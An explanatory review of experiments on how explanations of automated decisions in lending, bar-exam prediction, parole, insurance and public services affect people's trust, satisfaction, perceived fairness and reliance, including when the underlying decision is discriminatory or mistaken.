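# How explanations affect trust and satisfaction when an AI decision is unjust or wrong

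## What do trust, satisfaction and reliance mean, and when is a decision objectively unjust?

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job or bail. Many of these systems give an explanation with the decision, such as a list of reasons or a score with the main factors behind it. Researchers in computer science, psychology and law study how these explanations affect the people who read them, including when the decision is discriminatory, exploitative or mistaken. In those cases, an explanation might expose the fault, or it might leave people satisfied with a decision they should have challenged.

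In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to justify the decision, and then that it had relied on a credit rating from a scoring service, which used statistical methods and combined data from various databases. This explanation was true and easy to follow, but the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman needed more than a year to investigate how the rating was produced, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The man had no payment defaults on file, so the system scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and nobody looked at his income. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than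 Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018 the national equality tribunal ruled that this was multiple discrimination.

### Two groups of people and several kinds of explanation

The Finnish applicant was a decision subject, the person a decision is about. An advised user, such as a loan officer or a doctor, sees an AI recommendation and then makes the decision. Decision subjects want to know whether the system treated them fairly, what would have changed the result and whether to object. Advised users want to know whether to follow a particular recommendation. Researchers mostly study the two groups separately. They ask decision subjects how they feel about a decision, because decision subjects have no advice to accept or reject. With advised users, they can also count how often people follow the AI's advice.

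Two experiments show the difference. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, showed 58 people home-loan applications that an automated system had denied, and asked how fair and trustworthy the system seemed. The participants were judging other people's denials and lost nothing themselves, which limits what the study can show about real applicants. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, instead studied people who receive advice from an AI. They asked 600 lay people to judge from short online biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI recommendation and could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

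One of the applicants in the loan study earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000. His case can serve to introduce the main kinds of explanation:

- A feature-based explanation shows which inputs counted most: here credit history came first, the loan amount next and gender last.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, for example a co-applicant with an income of at least $800 a month.
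- An example-based explanation points to similar cases and their outcomes.
- A purpose explanation states what the system is for, say limiting losses from bad loans, without saying how it decides. The research literature calls this kind "teleological".
- A mechanism explanation states how the system reached its decision.
- A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information, as in "we declined the loan because the assessment was negative".
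- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer.

Explanations of a single decision are "local", and those of a model's general behaviour are "global".

A readable explanation may still be inaccurate. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains, and fairwashing is explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. Ordinary administrative habits can also produce false reasons. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that staff who rejected applicants had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu, and picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest denies the allegations. If they are true, Earnest sometimes gave applicants a specific but false reason, unlike the Finnish applicant,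 whose reason was true but left out what mattered.

### Trust, satisfaction and perceived fairness

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will perform well or treat people properly. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) reviewed the existing questionnaires and drew from them eight statements for users to rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). They also advised researchers to ask repeatedly during a task, because trust changes with experience and the older scales measured it only once, at the end.

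A trust questionnaire may measure more than one thing. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most common one on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, better than one. An explanation could therefore reduce distrust without increasing trust much, and a single averaged score would not show the difference.

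Explanation satisfaction is how adequate, clear and useful a person says an explanation is. Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent judges assess with a checklist. Their satisfaction scale has eight statements and is still in use. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, paired it with a separate trust questionnaire.

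To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how a cruise control works. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. They scored 30.00 on average, against 42.75 for the good ones. The difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant by conventional standards. The scale therefore probably detects bad explanations. But the explanations didn't involve unjust decisions, so the test doesn't show whether satisfaction drops when a clear explanation describes an unjust system.

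Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or system is. Psychologists divide it into distributive fairness (of the outcome), procedural fairness (of the process that led to it) and informational fairness (of the information given about it). Perceived fairness differs from outcome favourability, which is whether the person got what they wanted. People can resent a fair refusal or be pleased with a loan that a biased rule gave them. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that people judge a system against their own understanding of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. A system can therefore satisfy a formal fairness criterion and still seem unjust to people, and by the same reasoning, an unjust system can seem fair.

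| Measure | Sample statement, or what researchers count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I am wary of the tool" (agreement counts against trust) | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Explanation satisfaction | "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Procedural fairness | "Those procedures are free of bias" | Schoeffer and colleagues, loan study |
| Informational fairness | "The automated decision system explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" | Schoeffer and colleagues, loan study |
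| Reliance | How often people follow right and wrong recommendations | Schoeffer and colleagues, biography study |

These ratings tend to rise and fall together. In the loan study, trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.72 with informational fairness and 0.78 with procedural fairness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. One group of participants saw only the applicant's data, another also saw the ranking of the inputs, and a third saw the data, the ranking and three counterfactuals. Average trustworthiness was 2.92 out of 5 in the group with the least information and 3.83 in the group with the most. The model and its refusals were the same for everyone. The study had 58 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and Schoeffer and colleagues urge caution. Even with more participants, this design could not show whether the system deserved the extra trust, because nobody saw a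 fairer or less fair model.

### Reliance, and why it can part from trust

Reliance is the behaviour of following or overriding an AI recommendation. It is appropriate when people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. The first answer is useful because a person who says "professor" and then sees the AI recommend "professor" may have ignored the advice. Researchers therefore look at cases where the person and the AI disagree at the start. If the person was wrong and the AI right, they count how often the person switches (relative AI reliance). If the person was right and the AI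 wrong, they count how often the person keeps the first answer (relative self-reliance). Good judgment requires both rates to be high, since a person who always switches scores perfectly on relative AI reliance but zero on relative self-reliance.

*Beyond AI Literacy*, a 2026 review, warns that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgment. The review also reports that McGrath and colleagues shortened a 12-item trust scale to three items, and that the short version predicted people's intention to rely on a system, though people may not act on that intention.

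Behavioural evidence for this is weaker. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, between 38% and 44% of participants in every condition changed an approval to a rejection after the conversation. Of the kinds of trust in the model, only belief in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, relied heavily on AI answers that they trusted less than those of human experts. Social barriers to asking an expert were part of the reason. This small qualitative study can't show how common such reliance is, but it does show one way that people can come to rely on a source they trust less.

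Trust and reliance can also differ for more ordinary reasons. People who are short of time follow advice they doubt, while people who are confident or think the stakes are too high override advice from a system they respect. Trust is also an attitude to a whole system, while people rely on it case by case. Someone can have a sensible level of trust in a system that is right 80% of the time and still not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

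### Wrong decisions and unjust decisions

A decision is wrong when it rests on a factual error, such as a prediction that a borrower will default when he would have repaid. It is unjust when it violates a fairness standard that doesn't depend on how participants feel. An accurate model can still discriminate. Men in the Finnish data did default more often than women, so counting gender may well have improved the predictions on average, but the tribunal objected that the lender had used group statistics instead of assessing the man himself. A scanner that misreads one X-ray in ten, equally often for everyone, makes mistakes without being unfair to any group.

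Removing a protected attribute such as race or gender from the inputs does not guarantee a just decision, because another input may act as a proxy for it. Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

Experimenters can make sure that a decision is bad without asking participants whether it feels bad. They can build a discriminatory rule into the model, as in an experiment on bar-exam results that used a racial rule. They can also write an openly exploitative reason for the decision, for example that an insurer charges a customer more because he is unlikely to shop around. For mistakes, they can use cases with a known right answer.

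They can also compare error rates between groups. Schoeffer and colleagues did this in the biography study, where they knew each person's true occupation. They chose 14 biographies, eight of which the AI classified correctly. All six errors followed gender stereotypes. The AI mistook three of the four women professors for teachers and three of the four men teachers for professors, but it misclassified no men professors or women teachers. Anyone who followed every recommendation would therefore get 57% of the answers right and reproduce a gap of 75 percentage points between women's and men's error rates in each occupation.

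Error rates are one of several reasonable standards, and these can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker, replied, also correctly, that black and white defendants with high-risk ratings were equally likely to reoffend.

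Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two standards collide. Four quantities are tied together in every group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. This gap follows from the difference in base rates, and closing it would mean letting PPV or FNR differ between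 the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people with a 70% score reoffend. The second is that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

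"Objectively unjust" therefore has to mean unjust by a stated criterion that an outsider can check without asking how anyone feels. Choosing the criterion is still an ethical matter, as Chouldechova says of fairness in general. Some experimental methods are more open to dispute over that choice than others. If a model has unequal error rates, a defender can reply that it is well calibrated. Failing candidates because of their race is much harder to defend, so experiments that deliberately build in such a rule give the strongest grounds for calling a decision bad.

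### Telling more acceptance from better judgment

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 50 of them. One group of users sees only the advice, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 (60%) | 37 (74%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 (50%) | 32 (64%) |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 55 | 69 |
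| Discernment | 10 points | 10 points |
| Users' accuracy | 55% | 55% |

Discernment is the gap between how often people accept right output and how often they accept wrong output. Users' accuracy is the number of right answers they accepted plus the number of wrong answers they overrode, which was 55 both without explanations (30 + 25) and with them (37 + 18). The explanations made people more willing to accept the output, so they accepted seven more right answers but overrode seven fewer wrong ones.

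This pattern can be hard to see when the AI is accurate. If acceptance rates stay the same but the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, explanations raise users' accuracy from 58% to about 66%, although people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in only 20 cases, the same explanations lower users' accuracy from 52% to about 44%. An experiment that reports better decisions with explanations may therefore show only that people followed an AI that was usually right more often.

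The same test applies to attitudes, which should differ between good and bad decisions. Suppose an explanation raises trust from 3.0 to 3.6 for a fair lender and by the same amount for a lender that discriminates. The explanation hasn't helped people tell which lender deserves their trust. It would have helped if trust had risen to 3.6 for the fair lender and fallen to 2.4 for the other. The same comparison is needed for satisfaction and perceived fairness, so an experiment must include both good and bad decisions, each with and without the explanation.

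## Do people trust a discriminatory model more when they are shown more explanation?

Few experiments include both a fair and an unfair system, each with and without an explanation. The experiment with the most plainly unjust model has no fair model for comparison, but it is the most direct test of whether true information can lead people to approve of a bad rule. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which US law graduates take before they can practise. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It ignores grades, class rank and admission test scores. Of three groups shown different amounts of information about the model, the group shown the most trusted it the most.

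### How a racial rule can be 93.7% accurate

The data cover about 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. On these data the model is right 93.7% of the time, which is less often than a rule that passes everyone, since 94.8% of the candidates passed.

The cause is class imbalance, where one outcome is much more common than the other, so a rule can reach high accuracy just by predicting the common one. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* that if few people have cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" will be highly accurate but never find a case. They left disease rates out of their survey because they expected participants to misread them.

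The two accuracy figures also reveal how badly the bar-exam model treats Black men. Out of every 1,000 candidates, let p be the number of Black men who passed and f the number who failed. Passing everyone produces 52 errors, and the racial rule produces 63. The two rules disagree only about Black men. There, the racial rule corrects f errors and makes p new ones:

63 = 52 − f + p, so p − f = 11

More Black men passed than failed, so the model is wrong about most of the people it predicts will fail. These errors barely lower its overall accuracy because Black men were a small part of the data.

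### What each group saw

The participants worked as advised users. They read the profiles of eight candidates in random order, saw the model's prediction for each one and then judged whether the candidate would pass. Correll and colleagues recruited them on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and assigned them at random to three conditions:

- Baseline (28 people): some background on the model, including the prestigious university where computer scientists developed it, the candidate's profile and the prediction.
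- Model (27 people): the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- Everything (28 people): all of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Everything the researchers added was true, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The accuracy statistics came without the 94.8% figure that would have put them in perspective. The charts compared the candidate with others on each recorded trait, which made it look as if the model had weighed all of them when it had used only race and gender. The similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a participant could see that a similar Black man had passed without learning that the model would have predicted that he would fail.

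The researchers deliberately left out measures that would have exposed the rule, such as a score for how much each input counted. They call the additions "trust junk", a term from earlier work by Wall and colleagues for material that increases trust without giving people useful information about the model.

### More trust, and fewer objections

| | Baseline | Model | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
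| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (pooled) | 69.5% (pooled) | 82.6% |
| Trust (total score) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Explanation satisfaction (total score) | 26.4 (pooled) | 26.4 (pooled) | 34.2 |
| Fairness with respect to race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The difference in agreement is about one candidate out of eight. Trust was significantly higher in the Everything group than in the Baseline group, and the Model group did not differ significantly from either.

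The level of trust is less clear, because Correll and colleagues report totals over several questions without stating the possible range. They adapted the scales of Hoffman and colleagues, on which totals run from 8 to 40. If they used seven answer options, as they did for the fairness questions, totals would run from 8 to 56. A trust score of 25.3 is just above the midpoint of the first range (24) but well below the midpoint of the second (32). People who saw everything may therefore still have had doubts about the model, even though they trusted it more than the others did.

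Participants' written comments are more troubling. In the Baseline group, 12 of 28 people (43%) mentioned a problem with race or gender, and eight said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were rarer in the groups that saw more explanation. Three people, one in each group, partly understood what drove the predictions, for example by naming race along with family income, but nobody identified the rule. Participants called the model fair in 19 comments, and one wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

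Even people who criticized the model often did so for the wrong reasons. One law student called it unfair because test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect guides to who will pass, but the model used none of them. The student was right to distrust the model, yet an appeal on these grounds would have failed.

People who notice a racial difference may still accept it if they assume it has a legitimate cause. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, many of them from a university computing department or data science groups, to rate imaginary cancer-detection models. When participants learned that models trained separately on two racial groups differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a model trained on both groups as fairer if it kept that gap than if it closed it.

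### How strong the bar-exam evidence is

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 83 participants. The published statistics imply a large trust gap between the Everything and Baseline groups, about 0.8 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. The experiment dates from July 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it yet.

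The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust. Participants answered four questions, about racial bias, gender bias, bias in general and ethics. Only the answers about race differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.035), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four questions. The other averages differed in the same direction, but chance could explain those differences.

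It is also unclear which additions mattered, because the conditions differed in the kind of information as well as the amount. The racial-fairness rating rose when participants saw the accuracy statistics and did not change with further additions. Agreement and satisfaction were clearly higher only in the group that also saw the charts and similar candidates. No group received useful extra information, such as the importance of race in the prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more explanation from the effect of more irrelevant explanation.

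Some of the extra agreement may have had little to do with trust. The charts and similar candidates gave information about the person as well as the model, and participants may have used it to form their own opinion. Most candidates in the data passed, so someone who saw three similar people pass might have predicted a pass and agreed with the model by coincidence. Participants did not record their own answer before seeing the model's prediction. A first answer would have helped to distinguish independent agreement from reliance on the model.

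Correll and colleagues also report more over-reliance in the Everything group, 89.3% against 75.3%. These figures are the share of participants' errors that came from following the model, not the share of the model's wrong predictions that participants accepted. Suppose the model is wrong about four of the eight candidates. Anna follows it in two of those cases and accepts all its right predictions, so 100% of her errors come from following the model. Ben follows it in three of the four and overrides one right prediction, so his figure is 75%, although he accepted more wrong advice than Anna did.

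The biggest gap in the design is the lack of a fair model for comparison. The discriminatory model did not improve from one group to the next, so the extra trust was unearned. But the same charts might have raised trust in a fair model by as much or more, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people tell a fair model from a discriminatory one.

### Fair and unfair decisions in one experiment

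*Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making* (Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) included this comparison in a study of 25 university students. The students saw simulated AI decisions about health insurance premiums and about whether a patient should be treated immediately or wait for the next free appointment. Some decisions came with a statement that the system was unfair, for example that men paid €30 a month more than women with similar profiles. Others came with a statement that it treated similar men and women alike, or no statement about fairness.

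The researchers paired each of these three versions with no explanation, examples of similar and contrasting cases, or the importance of each input. Each student judged all nine combinations in two scenarios, for a total of 18 cases. After accepting or rejecting each decision, the students rated six statements about trust and one about fairness, each on a four-point scale. The researchers then rescaled the ratings so that each student's lowest became 0 and highest became 1.

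The students trusted the system less when they read that it was unfair, but reading that it was fair did not significantly raise their trust compared with no statement. Both kinds of explanation, showing the importance of each input and giving examples, raised trust on average. Their effect did not differ significantly between the fairness levels (p = 0.296), which fits the worrying possibility that explanations raise trust in fair and unfair systems alike. When students were told the system was unfair, showing the importance of each input still raised both trust and perceived fairness, but examples did not significantly raise either.

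Explanations raised fairness ratings significantly for the unfair system but not for the fair one. However, a direct comparison of the two effects found no significant difference (p = 0.405). With only 25 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, so it does not show that explanations work equally well for fair and unfair systems.

Angerschmid and colleagues also analysed the 450 ratings as if each came from a different person. A few students who liked explanations could therefore have influenced the result many times over, and the p-values are probably too low. The rescaling hides whether anyone trusted the unfair system much in absolute terms. The students accepted or rejected every decision, but the published analysis covers only their ratings, so it doesn't show how much they relied on the system.

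The researchers also told the students about the unfairness, whereas the bar-exam participants had to infer it from eight predictions. Real applicants usually have even less information, since they see only their own prediction. The student experiment therefore tests whether an explanation softens people's reaction to unfairness they already know about.

*Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI*, a conference paper by the same team (Angerschmid, Theuermann and colleagues), reports the insurance half of the experiment. Its statistics are identical to those in the journal article, so it should not count as a replication. In the insurance cases alone, neither kind of explanation significantly raised trust in the unfair system. The evidence that explanations raise trust even after people learn of the discrimination therefore depends on combining the two scenarios.

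### Telling advised users about the bias

Information about a model's bias might lower people's trust in it, even if irrelevant information raises that trust. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 lay people who decided whether to grant parole. The participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right half the time, and half the charts showed high bias while the rest showed low bias.

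Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, not a significant difference. These figures combine the high-bias and low-bias charts, so they don't show whether people became more sceptical when the chart indicated high bias. On average, participants correctly identified the amount of bias from the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the version with the chart as less usable, at 65.2 out of 100 against 72.8. Usability is not the same as explanation satisfaction, but the contrast with the bar-exam study is uncomfortable, because people in that study were more satisfied with extra material that contained no information about bias.

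Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white parole candidates was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who judges 60% of cases correctly whatever the candidate's race would, by chance alone, have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and did not expect the unequal numbers to matter, but these figures follow the reported pattern closely. The longer series of decisions may explain all of the apparent improvement.

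### When more information lowers trust

The design of an explanation can matter as well as its content. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked whether visual design affects trust in a biased model in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*. For a larger project, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran eleven surveys with 818 people in total, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each survey showed seven loan applicants, a model's recommendation for each and a chart that explained it.

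One pair of surveys used the same kind of chart to explain a biased model and a fairer one. In a test sample, the biased model recommended loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. The researchers trained the other model to recommend loans at nearly equal rates for men and women, and for older and younger applicants, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. People trusted the fairer model 0.44 standard deviations more and saw less bias in it. So people can trust a better model more when both versions are clearly explained.

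Another pair of surveys used the same biased model and differed only in the chart. One chart was as simple as possible. In the other, moving the mouse over an input brought up additional graphs of how the recommendation would change with that input. Trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher with the more complex chart, although people understood the model almost equally well with both. This resembles the bar-exam result, except that the additional graphs were relevant, since they covered the applicant's sex. Changing the chart affected trust almost half as much as replacing the biased model with a fairer one.

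More information had the opposite effect in a third comparison. Everyone saw graphs from which they had to work out how much each input mattered, and one group could also read the direction and size of each effect directly. This group understood the biased model much better (by 0.68 standard deviations), saw more bias in it (0.22) and trusted it less (0.26). Kaufman and colleagues also found that, across the six kinds of chart they surveyed, people who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the bias.

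These smaller effects need confirmation. The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for all of them, but a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two groups of about 75 people would normally give a p-value of around 0.2. The analysis probably counted each person's many answers separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The direction is plausible, though, and would limit the bar-exam study's finding to certain kinds of explanation. More explanation raised trust in a discriminatory model when it was irrelevant or hard to take in, and lowered trust when it made the role of each input easier to see.

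Every participant in these surveys saw some explanation, so the only comparison of a fair and an unfair model, each with and without an explanation, still comes from the 25 students. Kaufman and colleagues also found a link unrelated to the charts. People trusted the model far more in cases where they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them, though none of them had applied for one.

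## Does a reason satisfy people whom an algorithm has denied or treated unfairly?

People affected by real decisions have more at stake than the people in the loan surveys. They have lost a loan, a purchase or a nursery place, and a reason may be all they get. Psychologists studied how people react to such reasons long before companies automated refusals, often in workplaces where managers had to announce bad news.

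### Explaining a pay cut

A classic study took place in three American factories owned by the same company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks in two of them instead of laying people off. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, randomly chose which of these two factories would get a full explanation of the cut from managers and which would get a brief one. Pay in the third factory stayed the same.

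The full explanation lasted about 90 minutes. The company president showed charts of the lost revenue, told the workers that his own pay would fall too, repeatedly said he was sorry and took questions for about an hour. In the other factory, a vice president also blamed the lost contracts, but the meeting lasted about 15 minutes. He showed no figures and offered to answer "one or two questions" before he caught a plane.

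| | Full explanation | Brief explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stock during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Fairness of pay before the cut (20 to 90) | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fairness of pay during the cut (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

Greenberg estimated theft from the share of tools and supplies that waste, sales and normal use could not account for. This share was 5.2 percentage points higher after the brief explanation of the pay cut than in the factory that had no cut, and 2.0 points higher after the full explanation. Workers who heard the full explanation thought their pay was almost as fair as before.

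The study is valuable because it measured what people did, while most later research on algorithms relies on ratings. But each condition had only one factory, so a local difference, such as how strongly workers disapproved of stealing, could account for part of the result. The full explanation combined more facts, more sympathy and a more senior speaker, so the study cannot show which of these calmed people.

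Later research supports the general finding. *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was, and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew afterwards. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that believable excuses generally worked better than justifications. In an excuse, a manager denies responsibility or points to mitigating circumstances. In a justification, the manager accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right.

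An excuse can be believable without being true. The one given at the factory meeting was probably true, because Greenberg helped to prepare the meeting's charts from the company's accounts. But the workers had to take it on trust, and a convincing false story might have calmed them just as well. People whom an algorithm has refused are in a similar position, since they can rarely check the reason they get.

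### Stating the purpose instead of the mechanism

Companies that use algorithms to refuse customers often cannot explain how the algorithms work because they are too complex, or do not want to because they are trade secrets. In *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) investigated whether companies could satisfy customers by stating only the algorithm's purpose.

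Their field experiment took place on an e-commerce platform, where an algorithm blocked purchases when it estimated that the buyer had too little money in the account. The researchers' own summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, reports a sample of 16,399 blocked purchases worth about $164 on average. The standard message told customers that the company had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, about 2,300 in total, the company added that it blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers".

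Customers who read the additional sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact customer support. When they did, the company closed their inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. They were no less likely to complete a purchase. MSI's *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, an announcement of a talk on the research, describes the standard message as a placebic explanation, meaning one that offers an empty reason. The experiment therefore compared stating a purpose with giving an empty reason, rather than with giving no reason.

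The size of the effect is hard to judge. INSEAD Knowledge reports that every customer who saw only the standard message contacted support, which would mean that about 93% of those who read the purpose did too. A contact rate of exactly 100% is hard to believe for ordinary purchases. The figure may be an index that sets the standard message at 100, in which case the sentence stating the purpose could have prevented far fewer inquiries than the figures suggest.

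It is also doubtful that the sentence gave customers the real reason. The algorithm rated "elite" customers as trustworthy based on their past purchases and let them go ahead without enough money, on the assumption that they would soon top up their accounts. This exemption makes more sense if the company mainly wanted to be sure of payment than if it mainly wanted to protect customers' finances.

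A fall in inquiries isn't necessarily good for customers either. Some people contact support to report a mistake, and the result combines customers who lacked the money with any whom the algorithm wrongly blocked. A soothing sentence could lead wrongly blocked customers to miss their chance to contest the decision.

The researchers then compared purpose and mechanism explanations in online experiments. In one, participants failed a test of visual perception. Some learned where they had gone wrong (a mechanism explanation), some learned only the purpose of the test, and some got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who knew their mistakes were more likely to retake it and were more satisfied than the others. When they could not retake it, the two explanations satisfied them equally, and both satisfied them more than no explanation did.

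This reaction is reasonable, because knowing your mistakes is most useful when you can try again. But it also makes satisfaction a poor guide to how much an explanation reveals. People noticed the gap in the purpose explanation only when they needed the missing information. An applicant who doesn't know he can appeal, or doesn't expect to succeed, may be satisfied with a reason that would be useless in an appeal.

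In another experiment, participants had to answer extra questions and were all told what the questions were for. One group also read a simple account of how an algorithm had selected them, another read that they had been selected by "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained", and a third was told only the purpose. Participants rated the black-box version least satisfying and least fair, while the purpose alone did as well as the purpose with the simple account. A company that admits it cannot explain its algorithm may get a worse reaction than one that says nothing about how it works.

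People found purpose explanations fair even though an algorithm with a fair goal may use an unfair mechanism, according to another version of the working paper's abstract. The bar-exam model, which failed every Black man, had a respectable purpose, which was to predict who would pass. A fair model would have had the same purpose, so a purpose explanation could not have helped anyone tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that regulators teach consumers that a fair goal does not guarantee a fair mechanism.

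### Reasons for refusals by public agencies

A public agency usually has to explain its decisions more fully than a shop does. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested several kinds of reason on 4,250 people in Germany, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and education. The participants read about three people whose requests were refused: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual nursery place close to home, and a graduate who wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. About half read letters signed by an official, and the others read that the decisions were fully automated.

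The researchers also varied the reason in the letter. Some participants saw no reason, some read only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some read the rule itself. Two other groups read the rule and a reason specific to the case. For the nursery place, one of these groups read that the nurseries the mother had chosen were full. The other read a counterfactual, which said she could have had an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.

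Participants rated the fairness of each decision and how appropriately the agency had treated the applicant, both from 1 to 7. These are the averages of the two ratings:

| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| The rule | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| The rule and a reason specific to the case | 4.0 | 3.8 |

A specific reason raised the ratings of automated decisions by more than a point and closed most of the gap between automated and human decisions. The sample was large, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. But even the best reasons only brought people to a roughly neutral view, around 4, the middle of the scale. The participants were also judging what had happened to somebody else, and someone who has just lost a nursery place may be harder to persuade.

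Participants did not always prefer the more useful reason. In the nursery case, the mother could learn from the counterfactual what she could change, yet participants rated it as less fair than the plain statement that the nurseries were full, perhaps because it made the refusal sound like her own fault. In the university case, when an official had decided, participants rated the reference to applicable regulations as highly as the specific reasons, although it gave the student no information about her application.

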